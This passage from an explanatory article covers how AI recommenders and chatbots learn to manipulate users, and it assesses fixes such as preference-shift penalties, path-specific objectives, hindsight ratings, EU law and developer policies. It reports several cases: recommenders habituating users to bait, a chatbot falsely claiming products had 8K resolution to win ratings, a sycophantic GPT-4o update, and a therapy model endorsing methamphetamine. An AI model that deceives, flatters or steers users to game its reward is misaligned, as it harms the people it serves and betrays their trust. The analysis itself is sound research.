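Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender changed people's preferences until they liked choices that would have been worthless to them before. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by nearly 30%, a loss few companies would readily accept.

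These figures come from training and evaluation with the simulation's true rules of preference change, which no real company would have. The learned user model overestimated the total for the recommender without a penalty, putting it at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. When the researchers trained that recommender on the learned model as well, the error grew, with an estimate of 7.17 against a true total of 3.36, possibly because training found choices the model overrated. The penalised recommender still scored higher in every comparison, but a worse user model could reverse the order, and developers would then release the manipulative version because it had scored higher in their own evaluation.

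The choice of safe shift can defeat the penalty even if the user model is perfect. Consider again the user whom a single bait item permanently habituates, with click probabilities standing for value. A random feed would soon show her bait, so her "natural" preferences are those of a habituated user. In the long run, each version of her values the two kinds of item as follows:

| Version of the user | Useful items | Bait |
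|---|---|---|
| As the recommender makes her | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| As she was at the start | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| As a random feed would have made her | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The penalised recommender serves bait. Replacing the random feed with a feed of useful items changes the third row to 0.5 and 0.4, but bait still scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.5. Useful items score higher only if each of the two safe versions counts more than twice as much as the current one. A heavier penalty also discourages more of the harmless changes that nobody thought to list as safe.

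### Giving no credit for changing the user

A penalty makes changing the user more expensive, but the system can still gain by it. A *path-specific objective* removes the gain. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then score an action *a* by

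U(a, Z_ā)

where *U* is the total reward and *Z_ā* is how the delicate part would have developed if the system had taken some default action *ā* instead. An action therefore earns nothing for effects that come about by changing the delicate part.

In one illustration of path-specific objectives, a machine tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the machine can push him into a river. An ordinary learner pushes him in and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the machine calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because the objective doesn't require it to keep him where he was.

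If the designers apply this to the user who can be habituated, and keep her state fixed at its starting point, the recommender values bait at 0.4 and useful items at 0.5 in every round. It therefore shows useful items, and the designers have no weights to get wrong. But if the default is instead a random feed, the recommender's calculations include her becoming habituated anyway, so it values bait at 0.9 and serves it.

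Farquhar and colleagues tried several defaults in the toy news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since it seemed fair for the service to earn loyalty through good recommendations. Interests then drifted more slowly than under ordinary training. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Interests still drifted because these readers become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster.

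So removing the incentive protects users only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Suppose the articles that most interest a man, given his present views, would also radicalise him. A recommender that gets no credit for radicalising him will still show him those articles, because he clicks on them today.

Estimating these scores is also difficult. After a woman has been shown a year of bait, nobody can observe what she would have clicked if her tastes had developed without it. Experiments generally can't measure such effects over more than one step, so developers must rely on simulations or simplifying assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question.

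### Collecting ratings after the consequences

Some users give high ratings because of false expectations, like the customer who believes she has a ticket. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the user has seen the consequences of her decision. Waiting for real consequences can be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the method uses a language model as a *world model* to simulate them.

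The two kinds of rating estimate different quantities:

Immediate rating: E[U | the user's beliefs]

Hindsight rating: E[U | the world model's prediction]

*U* is how well things turn out for the user. The assistant can raise her own estimate of *U* by making her too optimistic, but it can't raise *U* itself that way as long as the world model's predictions of how a purchase will turn out don't depend on the conversation.

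In the main experiments, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products whose details they couldn't see. Each customer's result was scored −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their results got worse. When a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told her that none did.

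Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase turned out | −0.16 | 0.43 |
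| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

If a trial had measured only what is in the first row, the two chatbots would have scored about equally well, with the misleading one slightly ahead. OpenAI relied on this kind of trial before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Liang and colleagues argue that even if the world model is wrong, the assistant has no reason to distort the user's expectations, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells her. That seems right about expectations, but the assistant can still influence her decision. Suppose a television suits 30% of customers, but the world model predicts that it suits 70%. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying is worth −0.4 on average, but the world model puts it at 0.4. The assistant then earns reward for getting her to buy, which it could do by lying. The hindsight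 method removes the reward for making a bad outcome look good, but the assistant can still earn reward by steering people to whatever the world model overrates.

Of the three methods, penalizing preference shifts depends most on an accurate user model, because it requires predicting how preferences would change under recommenders that nobody has tried. A path-specific objective that holds the user's state fixed needs only a good record of the starting point. If the record or the default is wrong, the recommendations may be bad, but the system still has no incentive to change the user. Hindsight ratings depend more on a good model of consequences than on a good model of people, because real users can make the decisions and give the ratings themselves.

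Feedback given in hindsight also works best when the user can easily see the consequences and still judges them by the same standards as before. A shopper can check whether her television has 8K resolution. But someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy theory may be just as grateful a month later, because they now judge the chatbot's claims by their new beliefs.

### What EU law prohibits

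Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act could apply to exploitation. Paragraph 1(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and paragraph 1(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice has the objective, *or the effect*, of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

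The words "or the effect" matter because they can cover exploitation that nobody intended. If a chatbot had learned from ratings to encourage drug users to relapse, its provider couldn't escape the prohibition merely by showing that it had wanted to satisfy users. The word "purposefully" in paragraph 1(a) is less helpful, because it may not cover a technique that a system learned by itself. The European Commission has issued guidelines on these prohibitions, but the courts will ultimately decide whether such a technique can be purposeful. Paragraph 1(b) does not list every trait that a model can learn to target, such as being gullible or liking the colour red.

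Most clickbait falls outside both prohibitions because it doesn't cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms in their experiments, partly because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society. Paragraph 1(a) also requires that the technique lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, so regulators have to solve the baseline problem too.

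The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Violations may be hard to prove. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but the legal scholar Willis, cited by Carroll and colleagues, argues that this test works poorly when a company has tailored the advertisement to one person at one time of day. Willis also argues that such companies may generate so many versions that they can't monitor them all, or recover the one a particular customer saw.

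### What developers say they want

Akbulut and colleagues note that several AI developers now mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included rules against flattering users and steering them in pursuit of a model's own agenda. Two months later, the company released the GPT-4o update, which flattered users despite the rule because the reward signals in training favoured flattery.

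Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people come back because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This test could catch a model that is deliberately hiding something, but probably not the therapy model whose written reasoning presented methamphetamine as good for Pedro.

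### Whether strict limits would forbid teaching

Because harmful influence is hard to define, some researchers have proposed a stricter rule that counts all intentional influence on users as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this rule would forbid a tutoring program that learns which order of maths exercises works best. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it must act on that incentive to be useful.

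The same problem affects the technical methods. Suppose a student can solve 40% of fraction problems, and a good lesson would raise this to 80%. If the designers treat her knowledge as delicate and hold it at its starting point, the tutor scores both the lesson and a pointless game as though she would keep solving 40%, so teaching her would not raise its score. A heavy penalty for changing her initial state would have much the same effect.

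One reply is that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. The influence can then be judged by how they said they wanted to change. Another is that designers don't have to protect every part of a person equally. Farquhar and colleagues allow the news service to build users' loyalty but give it no credit for changing their interests. A tutor could likewise get credit for what a student knows but not for changing how she feels about herself.

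Both replies have limits, because users may agree to a goal without knowing how the system will pursue it, and designers may struggle to separate one part of a user's mind from another. A student who asks an app to get her through algebra has agreed to let it change what she knows. She probably hasn't agreed to lie awake worrying about losing a 90-day streak, even if the worry makes her practise. The designers could reward the app for her exam results but not for practice driven by worry, but they would first have to distinguish that from practice she does because she has started to enjoy algebra.
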